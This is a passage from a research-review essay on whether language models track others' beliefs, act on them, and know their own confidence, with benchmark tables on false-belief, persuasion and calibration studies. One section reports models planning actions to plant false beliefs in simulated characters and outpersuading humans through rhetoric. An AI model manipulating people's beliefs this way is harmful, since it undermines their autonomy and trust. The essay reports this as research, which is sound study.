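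Larger models did better on the false-belief stories but worse on the true-belief ones. The word "thinks" made models more likely to choose the old location, which helped when the character had missed the move and hurt when she had seen it. The table shows this for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of training, as the percentage of stories in which each model chose the old location. OLMo 2's training text is public, and the researchers checked that it did not contain these stories.

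| Model | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | Action, missed the move | Action, saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

*When “Thinking” Makes AI Less Intelligent*, an essay about this study, distinguishes between representing a situation and recognising the type of question being asked. OLMo 2 13B seems to do some of each. When the question used the word "thinks", the model chose the old location almost as often for a character who had seen the move as for one who had missed it. When the question described an action, it chose the old location 10% of the time for the character who had seen the move and 54% for the one who had missed it, so it was using information about what the character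 saw. The 32B model distinguished more between the two characters with both wordings, while the 1B model barely distinguished between them.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal response to "thinks" causes the bias. They recorded OLMo 2 7B's internal activity on matching "thinks" and action versions of the stories and calculated the average difference. When they added this difference to the model's activity on an action version, the model became more likely to choose the old location. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

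The bias probably comes from ordinary usage. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or knows otherwise, since a speaker who was sure would normally say "knows". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 41 open-weight models with those of 613 people on the same stories. "Thinks" pushed people towards the old location about as strongly as it pushed the typical model.

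What the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to it, and the average model got 56.4% of the answers right, not far above chance. The best got 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which they think might do better.

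A model that detects whether someone saw an object being moved may still not keep track of who that person was. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo 2 13B about the character who moved the object and therefore always knows where it is. The model's answers still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat.

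Rivière and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 at many points during its training. It generally learned to report basic facts, such as who moved the object, before it did well on questions about false beliefs. This order fits the idea that its answers about beliefs depend on a more general ability to track a situation.

In the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, training models to follow instructions reduced the influence of the wording, but further training in reasoning increased it. The increase seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes models more robust. However, the open models had to complete a sentence immediately, so they could not write out their reasoning first, as they had been trained to do.

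### Two worlds with the same logic

A causal model of minds has to do more than identify outdated beliefs. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could combine beliefs with desires and costs, and whether it did so the same way in different settings.

In the first setting, a character such as Jason stands in the corner of a room, with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about each container, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. The researchers went through all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open. Since the box is much closer, it makes sense for him to walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he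 dislikes.

Among several simple programs, GPT-4o's answers agreed most with those of the one that took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. Each of the others ignored at least one of these. Always choosing the nearer container does not by itself explain this agreement, although it would have given the right answer 85% of the time.

The second setting is a film festival. The box becomes a film that starts in 5 minutes, and the basket becomes one that starts in 90 minutes. The films last two hours, so the character cannot watch the first and still be on time for the second. Apples and oranges become action and romance, and waiting replaces walking, so every situation in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other.

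In both worlds, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the character's action, infer his beliefs from his action and desires, infer his desires from his action and beliefs, and infer both from his action alone. Each time, they also told it what the containers or films really were. They then calculated how well its answers in the first world predicted its answers in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

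| What GPT-4o had to give | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Actions | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| Desires | 0.18 |

Only the belief inferences transferred well, and that does not show they were right. GPT-4o had information about what was actually in each container, so treating the character's beliefs as true would have produced matching answers in both worlds. The low figure for desires matters more for a chatbot that has to work out what a particular user wants.

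A third test checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each world. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges and thinks the box contains only oranges, it should predict the same walk when given that desire and belief. The test accepted any beliefs and desires that led back to the original action, but GPT-4o still was not fully consistent in either world. It also failed a stricter test based on Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a mental state given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given that state, multiplied by how likely the state was beforehand.

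Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a unified model of how mental states cause behaviour. Their evidence counts against a causal model of minds, but they tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. They also expected correlations close to 1, which people might not reach either. For example, someone who would walk fifty steps for an apple may not be willing to wait another 85 minutes for a romantic film. The study compared GPT-4o with programs that imitate human judgements, so it does not show how consistently people would answer in the two worlds.

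### What happens inside a model

Sahin and colleagues looked inside a model while it solved false-belief tasks. Most of their work used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba. It processes text through 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads, for a total of 1,920 heads. Attention heads are small components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing.

The researchers wrote pairs of stories with the same correct answer, changing only whether a character's belief was true. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. She will look for it on Elm Avenue because she doesn't know it has moved. In the matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. She will again look on Elm Avenue, but this time the truck is there.

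They then ran the story with the outdated belief and saved the output of one attention head at the last word. They ran the story with the up-to-date belief next, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the head carries a signal that Alice's belief is outdated, the swap should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the second story. Juniper Lane was not the correct answer to either story, so a head that only carried the answer "Elm Avenue" would not have this effect.

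To measure the effect, they used logits, which are the numbers a model assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. If L stands for a word's logit, the score for a head in this example is:

score = [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] after the swap − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] before the swap

A positive score means that the swap moved the model towards Juniper Lane. The researchers scored every head this way and averaged each head's scores over many pairs of stories. The resulting 1,920 scores, which they call a fingerprint, show which heads matter for telling outdated beliefs from current ones.

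The researchers made a second fingerprint from pairs of stories in which the answer changed but the belief's status, outdated or up to date, did not. The heads that detect an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetch the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two fingerprints had a correlation of only 0.21, so they involved largely different heads. When both the belief's status and the answer changed, the sum of the two fingerprints predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore seems to detect whether the belief is outdated and then fetch the matching location.

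Sahin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, much as Zaitchik had done with children. A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to say where the picture shows the truck. They also used short Python programs. After the line `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old value when part of `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too. An old copy is outdated in the same sense as Alice's belief, but the program doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

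Largely the same heads detected outdated information in all three tasks. The correlation between fingerprints was 0.87 for beliefs and Python, 0.85 for photographs and Python, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The signal also transferred between tasks. The researchers calculated how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model read stories about beliefs. This changed the model's answers about as strongly as a signal taken from belief stories did. A signal from Python had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer from beliefs to Python was weaker, with the belief signal having only 36% of the effect of Python's own signal.

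Removing the signal from false-belief stories made the later heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding it to true-belief stories had the opposite effect. The signal therefore seems to determine whether the later heads attend to the old or the current information.

These results favour general tracking over remembered stories, since a memory of Sally-Anne stories would not explain why the same heads matter in Python. But the researchers used only three story scenarios and one Python template, all similar in structure, so a very abstract template could still be involved. They have not tested whether these heads matter in the more varied stories from ExploreToM. They repeated some analyses on one other model, Gemma 2 27B, where outdated beliefs and answers again involved mostly different heads.

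The results also do not rule out parts of the model that deal specifically with minds. Before a head can signal that Alice's belief is outdated, some part of the model has to determine that she did not see the truck move. In Python, the word "copy" provides the equivalent information. Sahin and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who had found a signal in belief tasks that depends on whether one character can observe another's actions.

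### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

One view is that it matters whether a model uses a process specific to mental states, because theory of mind is supposed to be about minds. In brain imaging studies, an area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which is usually interpreted as evidence that people have a specialised system for thinking about mental states. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the attention heads they identified. De Haan and colleagues describe a proposed rule that no simpler process should be able to explain success on a theory-of-mind test. The false-belief task breaks this rule if a model can pass it with the same process it uses for copied variables.

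Ullman gives another reason to care about the process that produces an answer. People may think it rude to ignore a person who wishes them a nice day, but not to ignore a recording triggered by a sensor, although the words are the same. He therefore thinks that false-belief tests could be valid for children even if a language model passed them without a theory of mind.

The other answer is that a general mechanism can be part of a theory of mind. The definition used here doesn't require a separate component for beliefs. Beliefs can become outdated, so anyone who reasons about them needs a way to handle outdated information. Zaitchik's photograph task suggested that children may also rely on a general ability, and not all neuroscientists agree that the brain area is specialised for beliefs.

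The second answer seems better for outdated beliefs. If a model reliably gave the right answer about each character, it would not matter much that it used the same heads for Python. The stronger evidence against a full theory of mind is that OLMo 2 13B mixed up what two characters knew, and that GPT-4o's inferences about desires hardly transferred between two equivalent worlds. A mechanism that detects outdated information could help a chatbot notice that a learner driver has the wrong date for her next test, but it could not help it infer whether she wants tips or comfort.

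All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The newest, in the study by de Haan and colleagues, date from 2025, and most of the others are from 2024 or earlier. Researchers generally have to use open models to examine or change internal activity, because companies do not give outsiders this access to their leading models. Larger models may distinguish between characters' beliefs more reliably, or they may have learned a stronger template, as GPT-4 seemed to have done in 2023.

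Sahin and colleagues suggest testing stories with at least three possible locations, or with two characters who have different beliefs. With only two locations, a model can answer correctly using only a signal that the belief is outdated. If Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Bob last saw it on Juniper Lane, and it is now somewhere else, both beliefs are outdated, so the model has to match each belief to the right person.

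## Do models act on what they infer about another mind?

A model may match every belief to the right person and still not use those beliefs when it decides what to do. Suppose a learner driver asks a chatbot to plan her practice for a test on Friday, and pastes in an email that moves the test to Wednesday. The chatbot might correctly say, if asked, that she probably hadn't noticed the change, but still give her a plan that runs until Thursday evening.

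Nobody asks the chatbot about her belief, so it has to consider the belief unprompted and then change its reply because of it. A test question that mentions the belief removes the need for the first step.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 1,147 two-sentence stories, which language models wrote and people checked. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and predict whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. It is then told that she paid, and has to judge whether that was reasonable. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes, so the model has to supply the fact that people cannot see into a closed can.

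Mary doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

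GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below chance, so it was not guessing. It usually called the character's behaviour unreasonable, apparently because it judged the character by what the reader knows. It made the same mistake when reasoning step by step about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o argued that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the snake is dangerous.

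Part of the drop may come from the wording, since "reasonable" can also mean "a good idea", and buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea. But the behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

A bigger weakness is that SimpleToM has no equivalent of the true-belief control. Every main character lacks the key information, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100% on the first question. A model that tended to call behaviour unreasonable would do badly on the third, whatever it had inferred about Mary. The scores therefore do not show exactly how much information models infer about her but fail to use.

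Reminders give better evidence that models fail to use what they have inferred. When the researchers put a model's own answer about awareness into the prompt as a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement questions. It could evidently work out what followed from Mary's ignorance, but often didn't do so without the reminder. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised its scores by only about two points. GPT-4o also improved with the reminder, but still got only 42.2% of the judgement questions right.

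In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) reran the test on three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and a few steps of extra training on a solved question raised it further, to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved question without training it raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to take Mary's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen.

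The size of the gap also depends on the test and on how researchers run it. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 41.7% over the three questions in the original study and 69.4% in the rerun. On OpenToM, another test that Saxena and colleagues used, models scored at most 8.5 points lower at applying mental states than at recognising them. On a third test, Qwen scored higher at applying them than at recognising them. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026.

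### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The questions in SimpleToM are about somebody else's behaviour, whereas a chatbot has to choose its own. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Position*. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict other agents, including their actions, beliefs and feelings. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a particular partner by responding rationally to what that partner does. They argue that most theory of mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind.

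To measure the second, they use regret, which is the reward a player misses by not playing the best strategy against this partner. Over T rounds,

regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

where r₁ is what the player earned in the first round and r₁* is what the best strategy would have earned. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent always plays rock. The best strategy is to play paper every time, which earns 1 per round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

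The researchers had models play 100 rounds against opponents that always made the same move. They also asked the models to predict each of the opponent's moves, and calculated what the regret would have been if the models had always played the best reply to their own predictions. The simple program in the table just learns from earlier rounds.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
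|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly, but played hardly better than at random. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability is the standard game-theory solution, because no opponent can exploit it. It is also a generic answer, since it is the same for every opponent.

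Better predictions would not have solved the problem, because Llama 3 70B did worse than the simple program even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. Its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the program, which had to learn the pattern for itself. Riemer and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds. Making a model predict before it acts helps only sometimes. It raised GPT-4.1's earnings in the inspection game, but Mixtral's regret was still 0.64 when it was given its own predictions, 92% of which were correct.

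### The assumption of self-consistency

Psychologists can learn a lot from asking people about beliefs because they expect people to reason consistently. Someone who says that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket will probably rely on the same idea when deciding how to help her find it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this expectation fails for language models. A model's prediction and its action are separate outputs, and training does not guarantee that one will influence the other. If so, a high score on belief questions is weak evidence of how the model will treat anyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this disconnect the knowing-doing gap. Muchovej and colleagues also found mismatches between GPT-4o's inferences and its predictions, which suggest a lack of self-consistency.

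DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, the reasoning model in the last row of the table, played slightly better than the simple program, so it could clearly adapt to an opponent. But it correctly predicted only 63.7% of its opponent's moves, and would have done much worse by following its predictions. The knowing-doing gap had reversed, but the model's predictions and actions were still inconsistent.

It also did not succeed with every partner. Against tit-for-tat partners, which respond to the other player's previous move, its regret at rock-paper-scissors was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other, its regret against such a partner was 4.79, compared with 0.25, although it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves. In a coordination game, it did better than the program against both kinds of partner.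 *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) reports that people have limits too. They exploit simple patterns in an opponent's moves but have trouble adapting to complex ones.

These games show whether a model adapts, but not whether it attributes mental states. Beating an opponent that always plays rock requires detecting a habit, which the simple program does without representing beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about what a model can do, not whether it explicitly represents another mind. They also accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when a person wants only a prediction and will make the decision alone.

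### Working in a team

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), success depends more directly on what a partner knows. Agents with different private information work together in a simulated house and can exchange only limited messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room that its partner cannot enter. The partner can confirm this only if the first agent realises that the partner needs to be told. At the end, the researchers ask the agents what their partners know. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so that failures would not simply reflect trouble with moving around or handling objects.

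On the harder half of the test, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini Pro completed the task in 6.7% of individual attempts, but got 63.3% of the belief questions right. In a sample of failures, 93% came from poor coordination, such as not passing on information that a partner needed.

The results on the standard half were less one-sided. OpenAI's o3 completed 12.5% of its attempts and got 34.2% of the belief questions right, but Gemini Pro completed 39.2% and got only 27.5% right. The zero on the harder half is partly due to its design, because a program wrote those tasks from examples that were mostly tasks leading models had failed. Completing a task also takes many correct steps rather than one correct answer, so a lower percentage for tasks does not by itself show that a model failed to use what it had inferred.

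### Users who misunderstand their own problem

For a chatbot, the most important beliefs to infer are usually the user's. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 390 cases in which a simulated user has a false belief that affects the task. In one case, a home cook making Chinese hot pot thinks sesame paste works like a stock cube, and asks for help when it won't dissolve in boiling water. InternLM, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch, while GPT-5 told him that the paste is a dipping sauce.

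Ruan and colleagues describe the ideal inference with Bayes' rule. A model that has not seen what the user did can use only how common each misunderstanding is among people with this problem, so its guess is generic. The user's actions can turn that guess into a model of that person, because some misunderstandings explain those actions better than others.

The researchers gave models either no record of the user's actions or a record of up to ten turns. Another language model then scored how well each model explained the belief, described the user and solved the problem. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100, first without the record and then with ten turns.

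| Area | Explaining the belief | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42.2 → 61.3 | 38.8 → 81.0 |
| Culture | 70.8 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 73.0 |
| Software | 68.4 → 70.2 | 39.9 → 69.4 |
| Education | 58.7 → 64.6 | 56.7 → 68.1 |

In software, GPT-5 explained the user's belief almost as well without seeing the user's actions as with them, so knowledge of common misunderstandings may have been nearly enough. Inferring preferences depended much more on evidence about the individual. In every area, seeing the record of actions improved solutions more than explanations of beliefs, probably because the record also contains facts about the problem. A model can therefore solve a user's problem without understanding what the user got wrong.

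Three of the models gave better solutions when the researchers told them what the user really believed and was like, and worse ones when the researchers gave them another user's belief and description. Ruan and colleagues conclude that understanding the user causes better solutions. The experiment shows that models use this information when they receive it, as with the reminders in SimpleToM. But it doesn't show that they rely on their own inferences in the same way, and a correct description of the cook's mistake also reveals much of the solution.

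The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on similar cases. The reward was 25% for explaining the belief, 25% for describing the user, 40% for the solution, and 10% for the format. With ten turns of actions, the model's solution scores rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points. Without the actions, its score on culture fell from 23.8 to 13.6.

It is doubtful that better belief tracking produced these gains, because the training also rewarded good solutions directly. The largest gain with ten turns was in culture, where the model's score for explaining beliefs fell slightly and its score for describing the user fell by 6.5 points. In software and education, its score for explaining beliefs rose by about four to six points. The scoring is also too rough to put much weight on small differences. When GPT-5.2 rescored the same solutions, it gave the same mark as the original judge only half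 the time, though the two were usually within a point of each other.

### Bringing about a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 40 people on 600 planning tasks. Each task specified what one or more characters in a simple simulated setting should believe, and the model had to bring this about through actions rather than conversation. The model therefore had to work backwards from the target belief to what a character needed to see, as a teacher does when choosing a demonstration. Some of the target beliefs were true and others false.

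GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. Both models and people were better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers consider encouraging for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. People's results varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a hotel.

For each task, the researchers wrote a matching set of questions about a story in which the characters already had the target beliefs. For the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the table shows how often four of the models answered every question correctly and how often they achieved the goal by acting.

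| Model | Answered every question | Achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models were much better at answering than at acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. Still, its success at answering questions about a task did little to predict whether it would complete that task. It passed both the answering and acting versions of 276 tasks, close to the roughly 269 expected if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. It also achieved the goal in 74 tasks without answering all of their questions correctly. GPT-5's results therefore support Riemer and colleagues' view that researchers need to test action directly.

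The tasks were much simpler than dealing with real people, because the characters had no wants of their own and always did as the model directed. Changing someone's mind in conversation may require less insight into that person than the planning tasks do. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* reports that models outperformed human persuaders, including when the researchers measured changes in people's real beliefs. The researchers suggest that the models succeeded through rhetoric, without explicit reasoning about the other person's mind. If so, the same arguments might work on many listeners, much as the same tips suit seventy of the hundred learner drivers.

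## Do models know what they themselves know?

Suppose the learner driver asks a chatbot how long she has to wait before retaking her test. A wrong answer does less harm if the chatbot adds that it is unsure, because she will probably check. But the warning is useful only if the chatbot gives it more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If the chatbot adds it to every answer, it doesn't help her judge whether this one is right.

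Researchers test this kind of self-knowledge in four main ways. Most often, they ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. They also ask it to predict its own behaviour, such as the first word of an answer it has not yet written. In a third kind of test, they change the model's internal activity and ask it to report the change. In the fourth, they design games in which the model can answer, pass or ask for help, so it has to use its self-knowledge without describing it.

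### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every question. Model B's is 90% on 80 of the questions, of which it gets 72 right, and 40% on the other 20, of which it gets 8 right.

To calculate calibration error, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

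calibration error = (n₁/N) × |confidence₁ − accuracy₁| + (n₂/N) × |confidence₂ − accuracy₂| + …

where n₁ is the number of answers in the first group and N is the total. Both models have a calibration error of zero, since model A is right 80% of the time when it says 80%, and model B is right 90% of the time when it says 90% and 40% of the time when it says 40%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

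Model A: (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16

Model B: (72 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.12

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Every pair is a tie for model A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Model B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 of them, the two are tied in 672, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 64. Its AUROC is (864 + 672/2) / 1,600 = 0.75.

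| Measure | Model A | Model B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Model A's 80% matches its average accuracy but gives no information about any single answer. It is a generic answer about the model, like the flat 70% in the first section, and averages can do just as well in predictions about other people. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of case to explain why researchers should report discrimination as well as calibration.

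The difference matters when a model can pass on a question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a pass earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing. Model A should answer everything, because an 80% chance of one point is better than a certain half point, and it will earn 80 points. Model B should pass on the 20 questions where its confidence is 40%, and it will earn 72 points for right answers and 10 for passing, or 82 in total.

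### How accurate stated confidence is

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could state well-calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable and developers train them differently.

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning, and others ask for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 15 models, at 0.103, while five models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because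 it was overconfident about the spatial questions and the words in books.

The one human tester scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but for a different reason. The Brier score depends both on how many answers are right and on how well confidence matches correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by giving 82.7% confidence every time. The tester got only 70.5% right and would have scored about 0.208 by giving 70.5% every time. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the tester's score much more than Gemini's. This is only one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

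Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. Results also vary by subject. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports calibration errors on rheumatology questions of 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.331 for Microsoft-Decision-1. Microsoft-Decision-1 was far too confident overall, but it was still good at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.811.

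Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the same combination on much harder problems. In August 2026 they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave a probability for each and then spent up to about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or did not pose a clear question. The model settled nine of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

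On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of settling a conjecture, but it settled only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Even so, it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle (AUROC 0.714). It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

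If the model had given a generic answer of 10% for every conjecture, its Brier score would have been about 0.09, far better than the score for its actual estimates. But the actual estimates would help a mathematician decide which conjectures to give the model first, which a flat 10% could not do.

Nine successes are too few to measure AUROC precisely, especially as some of the conjectures had related proofs. The model had also chosen conjectures it gave high estimates. This tends to favour overestimates, so the model might have been less overconfident about conjectures somebody else had picked.

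### Privileged access

A model can get a good AUROC by recognising questions that are hard for every model, without knowing anything about itself in particular. Model B, for example, may have given 40% to twenty questions of this kind, such as long multiplications. That would fit Moran and Whiting's conclusion that models' self-knowledge is generic.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a person's ability to know their own mental states in a way others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without observing themselves, but others have to infer it from what they say or do. By this standard, a model's prediction about itself counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than a prediction by another model with the same public evidence, such as a record of the first model's past answers.

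One apparent success failed this test. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work by Song and colleagues, who found that such reports follow the style of the text and not the actual setting. Anyone who reads a wild sentence can guess that the temperature was high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

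*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on a record of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, so it seemed to have information that was not in the record. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

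Models can also learn to predict what would change their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

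Karvonen and colleagues trained models on many such cases to predict whether a particular edit would change their own response. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. The researchers do not claim that this requires introspection. A model could improve by learning which edits tend to change responses.

### Introspect-Bench and the Reality Check

Two papers reached different conclusions about whether models can introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., March 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench and concluded that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?: A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) concluded that the evidence for introspection was still insufficient.

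Introspect-Bench has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its own answer, such as the second word. It predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason about it first. It identifies which of several similar prompts led it to write a given text. It writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the same model to guess. The researchers did not let models reason in writing before making predictions about themselves, because the models could have written out the answer and copied from it.

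Naphade and colleagues then had other models make the same predictions about each model. On average, models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them. If there were no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 could also partly foresee how reasoning would affect its choices in the dilemmas. Its predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning more closely than its immediate choices did.

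Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, so a test must not be solvable from the model's input alone. The second is that the model must represent something about its own internal states, not merely use them. A model uses its internal states to decide whether a film review is positive, but that isn't introspection. Similarly, a simple program that printed a warning whenever a model's internal activity was unusually strong might be accurate without representing the model's states as states.

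They re-examined two earlier kinds of experiment. In one, researchers calculate a number from a model's internal activity as it processes each of several short statements, some of which describe unethical acts. They label each statement by whether its number is high or low, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Earlier researchers had taken success as evidence that models can monitor their own activity.

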